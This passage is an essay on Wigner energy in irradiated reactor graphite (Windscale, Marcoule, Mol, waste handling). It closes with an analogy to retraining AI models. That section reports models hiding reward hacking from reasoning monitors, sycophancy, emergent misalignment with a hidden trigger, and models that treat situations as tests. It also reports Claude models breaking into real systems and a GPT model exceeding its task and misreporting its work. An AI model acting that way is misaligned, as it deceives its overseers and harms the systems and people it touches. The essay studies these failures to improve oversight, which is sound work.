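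Using hot air mainly removes the risk of overheating the fuel at the start. It does not limit the heat released by the graphite itself. Graphite holding 500 J/g could become several hundred degrees hotter if the air moved too slowly to cool it, and the air would also supply oxygen.

Windscale could plausibly have used BEPO's method, though the heaters would have been large. One-fiftieth of a pile's full air flow is about 40 kilograms a second. Heating that air from 20 to 140 °C takes about 5 megawatts, which would warm 2,000 tons of graphite by 100 °C in about 11 hours if no heat escaped. Gallego and Burchell report that engineers in France and the United States adopted techniques similar to BEPO's.

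### Marcoule and Mol

G1, the first French plutonium reactor, at Marcoule on the Rhône, ran its graphite at 30–170 °C. Its operators annealed the graphite at up to about 300 °C to release stored energy and limit changes in the size of the blocks. J. Rappeneau and colleagues later drilled samples from the core and heated them to much higher temperatures. Samples they had first annealed at 800 °C gave off a burst of energy that peaked at 1,250 °C, while the peak for samples without that treatment came at 1,400 °C. The anneals at Marcoule had therefore left behind the energy with the highest barriers to release, as the release law predicts.

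The Belgians were more cautious when they annealed the BR1 research reactor at Mol after six years of running. According to *Reacteur BR1 première opération de recuit*, a report of October 1962, they unloaded all 28 tons of uranium and heated the empty core from inside with electric heaters, rather than using fission or hot air. The graphite had stored up to 90 calories per gram (377 J/g), enough to heat it from 100 to about 400 °C. They kept the peak temperature to 398 °C and held the middle of the core above 300 °C for 26 hours. Afterwards they measured less than 2 calories per gram left there.

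With no fuel in the core, an energy release that ran too hot could not burst a fuel can. But workers had to handle the irradiated fuel twice and received a radiation dose each time. Pile 1 held more than six times as much uranium, so emptying it for every anneal would have been a much larger job, although its fuel eventually had to come out anyway to go to the chemical plant.

### Running the graphite hot

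Power reactors avoid most of the problem because they have to run hot to make useful steam. According to the Environment Agency's *Wigner Energy in Irradiated Graphite and Post-Closure Safety* (2002), British power stations, both the early Magnox type and the later Advanced Gas-cooled Reactors (AGRs), release much of their Wigner energy during normal operation, a process called auto-annealing. At 250 °C, a defect with a barrier of 1.8 eV has a half-life of about half an hour, and one with a barrier of 2 eV about two days. The heat comes out gradually, and the coolant carries it off.

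The stored energy falls sharply at around 300 °C, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Graphite Behaviour under Irradiation*. Neutrons displace the average carbon atom in an advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR) about 20 times during the reactor's life. Yet storing 500 J/g would require only about one atom in 170 to be out of place at once, so nearly all the displaced atoms in an AGR must settle into lower-energy positions.

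Running a reactor hot removes most of the stored energy, but the loose atoms do not always return to their old positions. Above 300 °C, many of them join into large new sheets between the original ones, so the crystals still change shape, though less than in a cold reactor.

The Windscale operators could not simply have run the reactors hotter, because hot graphite reacts with air and the aluminium cans were already at risk above 400 °C. To run hotter, the power stations needed carbon dioxide as the coolant instead of air, and different cans.

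Some graphite stays cool even in hot reactors. In *Survey of Nuclear Graphite Waste*, a review for the American nuclear regulator, Wickham, von Lensa and colleagues (2025) consider the small amounts of stored energy in the lower layers of Magnox cores harmless. They are more cautious about the graphite pieces attached to the control rods in Russia's RBMK reactors, the type that exploded at Chernobyl. These pieces receive a very large dose of neutrons at only about 70 °C and may need special handling as waste.

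In 1987, Schweitzer and colleagues proposed that reactors in the United States could ignore stored energy in graphite that had always run at 70 °C or above. In the published data, the energy stored in such graphite could heat it from 100 °C to no more than about 300 °C. Colder graphite needed a detailed calculation only if its exposure had passed about 500 MWd per adjacent ton. Four research reactors had passed that exposure, but Schweitzer and colleagues did not think any of them could have a graphite fire. One of the four, a General Electric reactor, had been annealed in 1976 and had run very little since. The coldest parts of Pile 1 ran at about 20 °C, below the 70 °C cutoff.

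### Pile 2 and the energy left at Windscale

The fire did not damage Pile 2, but its graphite was also storing energy, so the pile could not have run for long without another anneal. The Atomic Energy Authority closed it instead of making the changes that the Fleck committee wanted first, so the energy stayed in the graphite. Newer reactors could supply the plutonium, which left little reason to spend money on an old air-cooled pile.

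Minshall and Wickham's figure of about 300 J/g for Pile 2 graphite came from a dowel and counts only the energy released below 600 °C. One dowel cannot represent a whole core, but if 2,000 tons of graphite held as much on average, the total would be about 600 billion joules, as much as Pile 2 produced in one or two hours at full power.

The graphite is not losing its stored energy at a useful rate. Wickham and colleagues report that comparable graphite from Pile 1, measured in 1958 and 1998, showed no change in how it released its energy. This agrees with the release law, which predicts that at 10 °C a defect with a barrier of 1.3 eV has a half-life of about 40 years, and one with a barrier of 1.4 eV about 2,500 years. Defects with barriers of 1.2 eV or less held only about 13 J/g of the energy in the Pile 2 dowel. Some of the Pile 1 samples had kept their energy despite coming from quite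 close to the burnt region, which is further evidence that the fire was local.

### Packing the graphite in grout

One plan for the waste is to put the graphite in containers and pour in grout, a fluid cement. Grout gives off heat as it sets, and Minshall and Wickham used the measured spread of barriers in the dowel to estimate how much Wigner energy this would release. They considered two slow cycles from 20 to 100 °C and back. One lasted four days, including two at 100 °C, and the other lasted twenty days, including ten at 100 °C.

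They predict that only a small part of the total store would come out. The slower cycle would release more energy but at a lower rate, because defects with higher barriers would have time to heal. Applying the release law to their figures for the dowel gives these approximate results:

| | Four-day cycle | Twenty-day cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Energy released (J/g) | 130 | 165 |
| Share of the energy measured below 600 °C | 45 per cent | 57 per cent |
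| Average heat while warming and at 100 °C (watts per tonne) | 500 | 130 |

These shares are not small, so Minshall and Wickham's description fits only if "total" includes the large amount of energy released above 600 °C. The true release may be lower than the table suggests, since their method overestimated the heat in the earlier comparison with experiments.

At 500 watts per tonne, a tonne of graphite gives off about as much heat as a small room heater, and a package that can shed this heat will stay near 100 °C. But Minshall and Wickham fixed the temperature in advance and left the effect of the released heat to separate calculations. If none of the heat escaped, 130 J/g would warm the graphite by well over 100 °C, and the higher temperature would release more stored energy.

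The Environment Agency reviewed models of a sealed repository, where setting cement, corroding metal, radioactive decay and microbes could all supply the heat that starts the release of stored energy. A package filled entirely with graphite could get hot enough to make the repository less safe. If grout took up half the package, it might absorb enough heat to prevent this. Nobody had fully checked these models against experiments, and the agency advised caution.

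Minshall and Wickham proposed cutting several samples from one piece of graphite, measuring the energy in some, putting the rest through a slow warm cycle and then measuring the energy left in them. This would avoid having to detect a tiny flow of heat over many days. The agreement between the 1958 and 1998 results is reassuring about storage at room temperature, but it does not show what happens at 100 °C.

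Another solution is to anneal the waste before packing it. Austria did this with graphite from its ASTRA research reactor, which had never been above 100 °C in service. Lexa and Kropf (2006), in *Thermal, Structural, and Radiological Properties of Irradiated Graphite*, measured between 25 and 572 J/g of stored energy, with the most in the graphite nearest the reactor core. When technicians first heated whole blocks, the inside became hotter than the furnace. When they heated the blocks again, the inside temperature lagged behind the furnace temperature, as it would in ordinary graphite. The team then heated the graphite at 400 °C for 24 hours, which removed 90–100 per cent of the Wigner energy.

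Their samples also show that total stored energy is a poor guide to danger. The sample with the second-largest store released its energy too gradually to heat itself at any temperature, while three samples with less energy could heat themselves because more of it came out at around 200 °C.

Engineers at Brookhaven did not anneal the graphite before breaking up the reactor core with a large excavator bucket. Wickham and colleagues describe how the engineers justified this using results from the graphite, which were comparable with Windscale's. Lorries then took the pieces away on public roads. Graphite in this condition is safe to handle as long as nobody heats it much.

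### Pile 1 in 2025

Plans to dismantle Pile 1 go back decades. In 2002 the Environment Agency reported that Pile 1's damaged core might not withstand an earthquake, whereas Pile 2 was sounder and dismantling it was less urgent. Investigators had photographed and sampled the piles in the late 1990s, and their results indicated that the piles could be dismantled safely. In November 2025 Wickham and colleagues wrote that the piles remained "largely untouched".

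Hampshire, writing a month later, says demolition of Pile 1 began in late 2018. He probably means the chimney and outer structures, since he also describes the core components and fuel as contained and sealed. If so, the two accounts are compatible. The graphite was still in place at the end of 2025, with up to 15 tonnes of fuel in it.

Workers have dismantled the Windscale Advanced Gas-cooled Reactor, the prototype for the AGR power stations, which stood on the same site as Pile 1. They lifted out its graphite blocks whole and stored them in concrete containers. Reports of a Windscale reactor being dismantled block by block refer to this one, not Pile 1. The job is a poor guide to how hard Pile 1 will be to dismantle, because the prototype never had a fire and its graphite had received much less radiation than that of a commercial station.

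### What nobody has measured

Designers now plan helium-cooled reactors that run far hotter than the Windscale piles. In the designs that Gallego and Burchell considered in 2011, the gas enters at about 250–260 °C, and the graphite runs between 250 and about 1,000 °C. At these temperatures, the graphite should store little Wigner energy of the kind that built up at Windscale. However, damage that forms in hot graphite is larger and more complex, and may heal only at much higher temperatures. If the reactor lost its coolant, the graphite could approach 1,600 °C.

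Gallego and Burchell found no measurements of how fast graphite irradiated at these working temperatures releases energy when heated above 1,000 °C. The closest results were preliminary ones from Rappeneau's group, which saw a very weak burst of energy in graphite irradiated at about 250 °C. The group had also found that the high-temperature burst came at about 1,500 °C in graphite irradiated at 70 °C, but at 1,750 °C in graphite irradiated at 170–190 °C. If that trend continues, the burst in a hotter reactor might occur only above the temperatures reached in an accident. But the evidence for the trend comes from four samples with different exposures, tested with an instrument that could not yet measure the amount of energy.

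The amount of stored energy is probably small. Graphite irradiated at 450 °C held at most 63 J/g, which would warm it by only about 30 °C at such temperatures. That figure comes from a fairly low dose, at which neutrons had displaced each atom about 0.4 times on average. The most exposed graphite in the planned reactors would receive that dose in about six months and, within two and a half years, pass the highest dose for which stored-energy data existed. Decades of running AGRs show that hot graphite can take far more damage in normal service, but they don't show how it would behave at 1,600 °C.

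Gallego and Burchell recommended measurements to settle the matter, but the gap in the data appears to remain. In 2025 Wickham and colleagues repeated the limits given in 2011, with data only for graphite irradiated at up to 450 °C and at low doses. They expect little trouble from Wigner energy in the new designs, but advise keeping all the graphite above 250 °C and checking the temperature at the outer edges of the core, where some energy could still build up.

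## What does Windscale suggest about changing AI models that are poorly understood?

The Windscale operators heated a core whose state they could measure at only a few points, and they trusted the method because it had worked before. AI developers are in a partly similar position when they retrain a model. They choose the training and test the result, but they understand only some of what happens in between. This analogy has no established place in AI research, and it cannot show how likely an AI accident is. It is more useful for examining how people decide that a change to a trained model has worked and is safe to repeat.

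### How developers change a trained model

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, uses a huge set of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a passage of text. Developers usually change a model's behavior by training it further. In supervised fine-tuning, they supply examples of good answers and adjust the weights to make such answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can also leave the weights unchanged and rewrite the system prompt, a standing instruction the model receives before the user's text.

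Each step of training moves the weights slightly in the direction that most reduces the error on the training examples. If *A* is the task in those examples, the simplest version of the step is

Δw = −η ∇L_A

Here *w* stands for all the weights, *L_A* is the error on task *A*, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The gradient, ∇L_A, is a list showing how fast the error rises as each weight increases. The same step also changes the error on any other task *B*, by roughly

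ΔL_B ≈ −η (∇L_A · ∇L_B)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Training on *A* also improves *B* if the total is positive and makes *B* worse if it is negative. The total is rarely exactly zero, because a model uses many of the same weights for very different tasks.

A developer can calculate this effect for one chosen task, but not for every *B* that matters, because people ask chatbots about almost anything. The formula also holds only for a single small step, and the gradients change over the thousands of steps in a training run. Developers therefore learn most of what an intervention did by testing the model afterwards.

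### What developers can see inside a model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model between the question and the answer. The interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, long aimed to explain a network fully by breaking it into understandable parts and describing how they interact. This has proved difficult, and Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has moved towards work that can help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. In December 2025, Smith described a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

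Some partial methods work fairly well. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) showed how to turn a model's internal activity into readable text. A second model learned to describe in words the list of numbers that the first model produces at one point in its working, and a third tried to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. The second and third models scored higher when the rebuilt numbers matched the originals more closely, so the description had to carry information about the activity.

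Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the team used this method to look for hidden problems. They found cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test, although its written output never mentioned one. The researchers checked these findings with other methods because the training rewards descriptions that help to rebuild the numbers, and such descriptions can still contain false statements. Lindsey reports that some of the monitors Anthropic runs on its models in use are now based on such tools, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

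Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another model can read it for signs of trouble. This older way of monitoring models is becoming less informative. Lindsey is concerned that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

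At Windscale, each thermocouple reading had a clear meaning, but the operators had only 66 thermocouples in 2,000 tons of graphite. Developers of AI models have almost the opposite problem. They can read every number in a model exactly and still not know what most of them mean.

### A penalty that hid shortcuts

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for getting a high score without doing the task properly. A model asked to fix a program might, for example, write code that passes the tests and does nothing else. Developers call this reward hacking and try to penalise it.

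*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied such a penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. The model wrote less about shortcuts but kept taking them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results in a passage that *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reproduces. Words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent during the run, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

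The table converts these percentages to counts to make them easier to compare. The counts start from 100 shortcuts and are based on the assumption that the number of shortcuts rose by 26 per cent, as the signs of hacking did.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On this estimate, silent shortcuts quadrupled, while openly mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. Words suggesting hacking fell much more, by over half, so anyone who relied on counting them would have concluded that the problem was shrinking when it had grown by about a quarter.

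Google also looked at a comparable run in which the scoring system no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. However, the run was small and wasn't part of any model that Google sells, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger ones.

The fuel thermocouples at Windscale were placed where the fuel was hottest in normal running, which was the wrong place to measure temperatures during a Wigner release. Both the release and Google's penalty made a useful gauge misleading when people most needed it. A physicist could have corrected the thermocouple readings, but Google's penalty changed what the model wrote, which was the gauge itself. A fixed correction would not have worked there, because the relation between what the model wrote and what it did kept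 changing during training.

The Google researchers could find the fault because they could check the reasoning against a separate measurement, the solutions. Such checks do not always exist in time. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control the content of its written reasoning better than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the test for this ability did not yet exist.

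### Good scores and a few doubts

In a simpler case, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 despite having had some warning. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault that developers call sycophancy.

The update combined several changes that were harmful together. According to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*, OpenAI had begun using ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. This weakened the main reward signal, which had helped limit flattery. ChatGPT's new memory feature strengthened the effect.

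OpenAI had tested the model extensively. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, lists standard ability tests, safety tests in high-risk subjects, hands-on trials by experts, and A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users and compare their reactions with everyone else's. It estimates that the company had hundreds of separate signals. OpenAI later said that the automated tests generally looked good and that users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not identify flattery. OpenAI's researchers had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the release tests measured it.

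The company released the update on a Friday. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was to give the automated results more weight than the testers' impressions.

The Windscale staff made a similar judgement at 09.00 on 8 October. They decided that the graphite was generally cooling, although many thermocouples showed rising temperatures. In both cases, people gave more weight to a favourable overall picture than to a smaller number of contrary signs.

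Another weakness of the A/B tests was that they measured how long people used the model and how often they pressed the thumbs-up button, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-ups. A model that had learnt to please users at the expense of honesty would do well on such a test, so the agreement between the training and the test was much weaker evidence than it looked.

Faulting OpenAI for not stopping at the first doubt would be too harsh. Experienced testers often find something odd about a new model, and Interconnects describes how hard it is to tell a real fault from an unfamiliar style. If every vague misgiving blocked a release, few models would come out. It would be more practical to follow up each misgiving with a specific test. Here the staff could have asked the model the same question as two users with opposite opinions and checked whether it agreed with both.

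### Narrow training with broad effects

An intervention can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to it. Jan Betley and colleagues showed this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or the treatment of people.

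The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were plainly harmful or hostile. Some proposed that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent. That is probably the fairer figure, because the eight questions brought out the effect well. Neither figure is an estimate of how the model would behave in everyday use.

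Two comparisons helped narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become hostile, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had requested it for a computer security class. The flaws in the code therefore cannot explain the effect by themselves. The effect depended on the assistant in the examples appearing to harm an unsuspecting user.

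In another experiment, the team trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The hostile answers then appeared only with that phrase. A tester who didn't know it would have found almost nothing wrong, much as the Windscale staff could miss a hot spot between two thermocouples.

Later researchers looked for the cause inside the models. In 2025 Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a feature, a recurring pattern of activity, that corresponded to a malicious character and grew stronger in models with this fault. In later work, OpenAI researchers collected 35 pairs of answers, each containing a good and a harmful answer to the same prompt, and calculated which features contributed more to the harmful one. Many of the top hundred concerned subjects such as outrage, fraud and hacking. The researchers also tested features one at a time to see whether changing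 their activity changed the model's behaviour. Other researchers found related features in two models with publicly available weights.

These results suggest a plausible mechanism. A language model learns from its original training text how different kinds of people write, including dishonest ones. If developers then train it on sabotage, the easiest change may be to strengthen a general pattern of malice, which also affects its answers on other subjects. This explanation is persuasive, but it came after the discovery, and developers can't yet use it to reliably predict how far the effects of new training examples will spread.

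The Windscale operators had a similar problem because they could not calculate how far a release would travel. In both cases, the effect depends on the intervention and on a history that nobody fully knows. The resemblance is limited, though, because the operators wanted the release to spread, while nobody who trains a model on computer code wants to change its attitude to people. Betley and colleagues also deliberately chose harmful examples, which a company would normally try to keep out of its training data.

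### Where the comparison holds

In each case, the remedy can itself be dangerous. The operators heated Pile 1 to remove stored energy, and the heating led to the fire. Google's penalty for shortcuts made them harder to see. But leaving the energy in the graphite was also dangerous, as the spontaneous release of 1952 had shown, and a model with a known fault does not improve if its developers leave it alone. Developers therefore have to assess separately the risk that an intervention is meant to remove and any new risk it brings.

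People at Windscale also took past success as proof of safety. They had heated the pile a second time in three earlier releases without serious harm. A short calculation shows how little that established. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of ending in an accident, the chance of *n* attempts in a row without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest accident rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, at the usual 95 per cent level, is the one that satisfies

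(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

After three attempts without an accident, the chance of an accident on each attempt, *p*, could still be as high as 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Counting all eight earlier releases lowers that limit to 31 per cent, and lowering it below 1 per cent would take about 300 attempts without an accident. The calculation also assumes that the attempts were alike, but both the graphite and the cartridges had changed.

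AI companies also draw on experience with earlier models, though more carefully. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have a severe hidden fault that affects their behaviour generally. It supports this claim with four kinds of evidence: the record of previous Claude models, experience with deliberately hostile training, a review of how the company trained the current models, and direct tests of those models. The report lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive". Both companies are right to be cautious. People most want reassurance when a new model differs most from its predecessors, and that is when the record of earlier models is least informative.

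The third likeness, repeating a step before the first has settled, is looser. Graphite went on releasing heat for hours after the operators stopped the chain reaction, so the second heating added to a process that was still under way. A model's weights stop changing when training ends, but people need time to learn what the training did, since some faults appear only after many people have used the model in many ways. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and then two further GPT-6 models within September 2026, and had planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October. At that pace, developers may start the next change before they have learnt much about the last. If something then goes wrong, they will find it harder to tell which change caused it.

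### Where the comparison breaks down

Stored energy follows a known law, so a physicist can test a few grams of graphite and work out roughly how the rest of that block will behave. AI developers are worse off than the Windscale operators in this respect, because no comparable law connects a set of training examples with everything a model will do afterwards. *Returning to ARC*, an essay on the state of alignment research, describes the available methods as "very crude tools to control how models generalize". It gives a guess of 20–30 per cent for the chance that existing methods of alignment and control fail before AI is broadly superhuman.

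AI developers are much better placed to experiment than Windscale's operators were, because they can copy a model exactly, retrain the copy and delete it if the result is bad. Windscale's operators had no copy of Pile 1. Pile 2 had a different history, and a failed experiment on either would have damaged a reactor that the country was using. In contrast, Google could compare training runs with and without pressure on the reasoning, and Betley's team could give the same starting model several kinds of training. Developers can also return to an earlier version of a model. OpenAI began restoring the old GPT-4o three days after releasing the new one, whereas the damaged core of Pile 1 was still in place 68 years after the fire.

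Copies help less with faults that nobody thinks to look for. If OpenAI had made 300 copies of the April 2025 model and run the same tests on each, all 300 would probably have passed. Repeating the tests reduces the uncertainty that comes from chance, but it doesn't reveal faults that the tests miss.

Unlike graphite, a model may also behave differently when it is being tested. A graphite sample in a laboratory furnace releases the same energy as it would in the pile if its temperature follows the same course. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a model can represent its situation as a test without any sign of this in its answers, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how the model will behave outside it.

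Restoring an old version also does not undo what the new one has done. This mattered less when models only produced text. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during security tests, after a misconfiguration gave them internet access. Deleting those models would not have reversed the intrusions. A developer who has published a model's weights also cannot recall every copy.

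Graphite has no goals, and it releases energy according to its temperature and defects whether or not a thermocouple is nearby. Developers train AI models to complete tasks, and a model that does this well may find ways round obstacles, including safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes that summer's incidents partly to poor security and partly to the models themselves, which showed motivated reasoning and a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". A model can behave this way without any wish to deceive. In Google's training run, the penalty fell on shortcuts that the model wrote about, so the training favoured shortcuts that it did not write about. Faults therefore tend to collect where the monitor cannot detect them. A hot spot between two thermocouples at Windscale was bad luck, but training a model against its own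 monitor rewards hidden faults. Precautions that would have been enough for Pile 1 are therefore only a minimum for AI.

### Written rules for stopping

The Windscale staff had written instructions for overheated graphite, but no rule for when a second heating was safe. A rule is most useful if it is written before the work starts, when nobody has yet promised a launch date. AI companies have partly adopted this practice.

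OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, the company will not release it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", safeguards must also be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A group of senior staff recommends which safeguards are necessary, the company's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

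These thresholds concern what a model can do, but GPT-4o's fault was in how it tended to behave. OpenAI promised afterwards that problems of behaviour would also block a launch, and in September 2026 it kept that promise by cancelling the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, of whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it accurately reported what it had done. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that it went beyond its instructions without checking back.

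OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 is the clearest example of a laboratory acting on a few bad results when much of the rest looked good, since the company had described the model as the best available at several kinds of work. The decision also had drawbacks for OpenAI. Jackson (2026) points out in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that it came the day before the company's developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic.

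Jackson's main objection is that OpenAI made the decision alone, and that a competitor under the same pressure might decide differently. He also notes that the UK's AI Security Institute had just reported that GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. A standard that only requires a new model to behave no worse than the last one allows the last one's faults to continue. Penney's committee had criticised something similar at Windscale, where staff had raised the piles' temperatures over the years without understanding all the technical factors. A fixed limit, or an outside body that can enforce one, avoids this drift. In November 2026 OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but these proposals are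 not binding.

### Checking the gauges for the job

Nobody at Windscale had worked out what the fuel thermocouples would miss during a Wigner release. The equivalent precaution for AI is to check, before each change to a model, whether the tests can detect the faults it might cause.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on its own for long periods. Staff trying it inside the company saw failures that the existing tests had missed. Those tests judged single actions, but the danger could lie in a series of steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from the failures, and began to monitor whole sequences of actions before it let a limited group use the model again. It found that improvement on the new tests went with safer behaviour in real use, which suggests that they measured something relevant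 to safety. However, OpenAI built these tests after the failures had occurred, which works only if the first failure is mild.

Developers can check their tests earlier by planting a fault. They train a copy of a model to misbehave in a known way and see whether testers who have not been told about the fault can find it. (Operators could have tested the thermocouples in a similar way, with a small, carefully limited heating at the front of the pile.) Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such a model to evaluate their method, and automated investigators found the planted fault more often with that method than with the alternatives. A planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one, so a pass does not prove much, but a test that misses a planted fault is clearly inadequate.

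Developers should also keep at least one measurement out of training. Google does this with written reasoning, which it does not penalise, and Dragan and Popa use the accidental run to explain why. The rule is hard to follow fully, because a developer who uses a supposedly independent test to find a fault, then retrains the model until the fault disappears, has begun to train on that test, even if the test's score is never fed into training automatically.

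Outsiders may notice a gap that developers no longer see. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. Windscale had committees that could have done similar work, but the responsible committee never discussed the records of the recent Wigner energy releases.

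### Waiting, and limiting what can go wrong

At Windscale, a rule against a second heating while any thermocouple was still rising would probably have prevented the fire. The closest equivalent for an AI model is to make one substantial change at a time and wait for evidence of its effects before making the next. OpenAI made several changes to GPT-4o together and had to work out afterwards which of them had caused the flattery. But developers improve models through many small changes, and testing each one alone would be slow and could still miss harm that arises only when changes are combined.

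The laboratories have paused mainly after something has gone wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI had a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked the need for stronger safeguards to that incident and to early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Yet soon afterwards GPT-6 Astra and its two companions came out within weeks of each other. These pauses show that a company can stop, but a waiting rule would apply after every major change, including those that seem to have gone well.

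The choice of method matters too. At Harwell, BEPO's operators replaced nuclear heating with preheated air, which could not by itself overheat the fuel. A developer can similarly limit what a newly changed model can do while its behaviour is still uncertain. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out safeguards for each stage, with models confined to isolated computing environments during research, monitored closely while staff use them, and given further protections at release. EconoTimes reports that the Hugging Face incident showed that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models, so OpenAI now also monitors most uses, including every internal use in which a model can operate other software. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing at 20 per cent during development. That is a substantial addition, and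 a company whose competitors do without it will be under pressure to reduce it.
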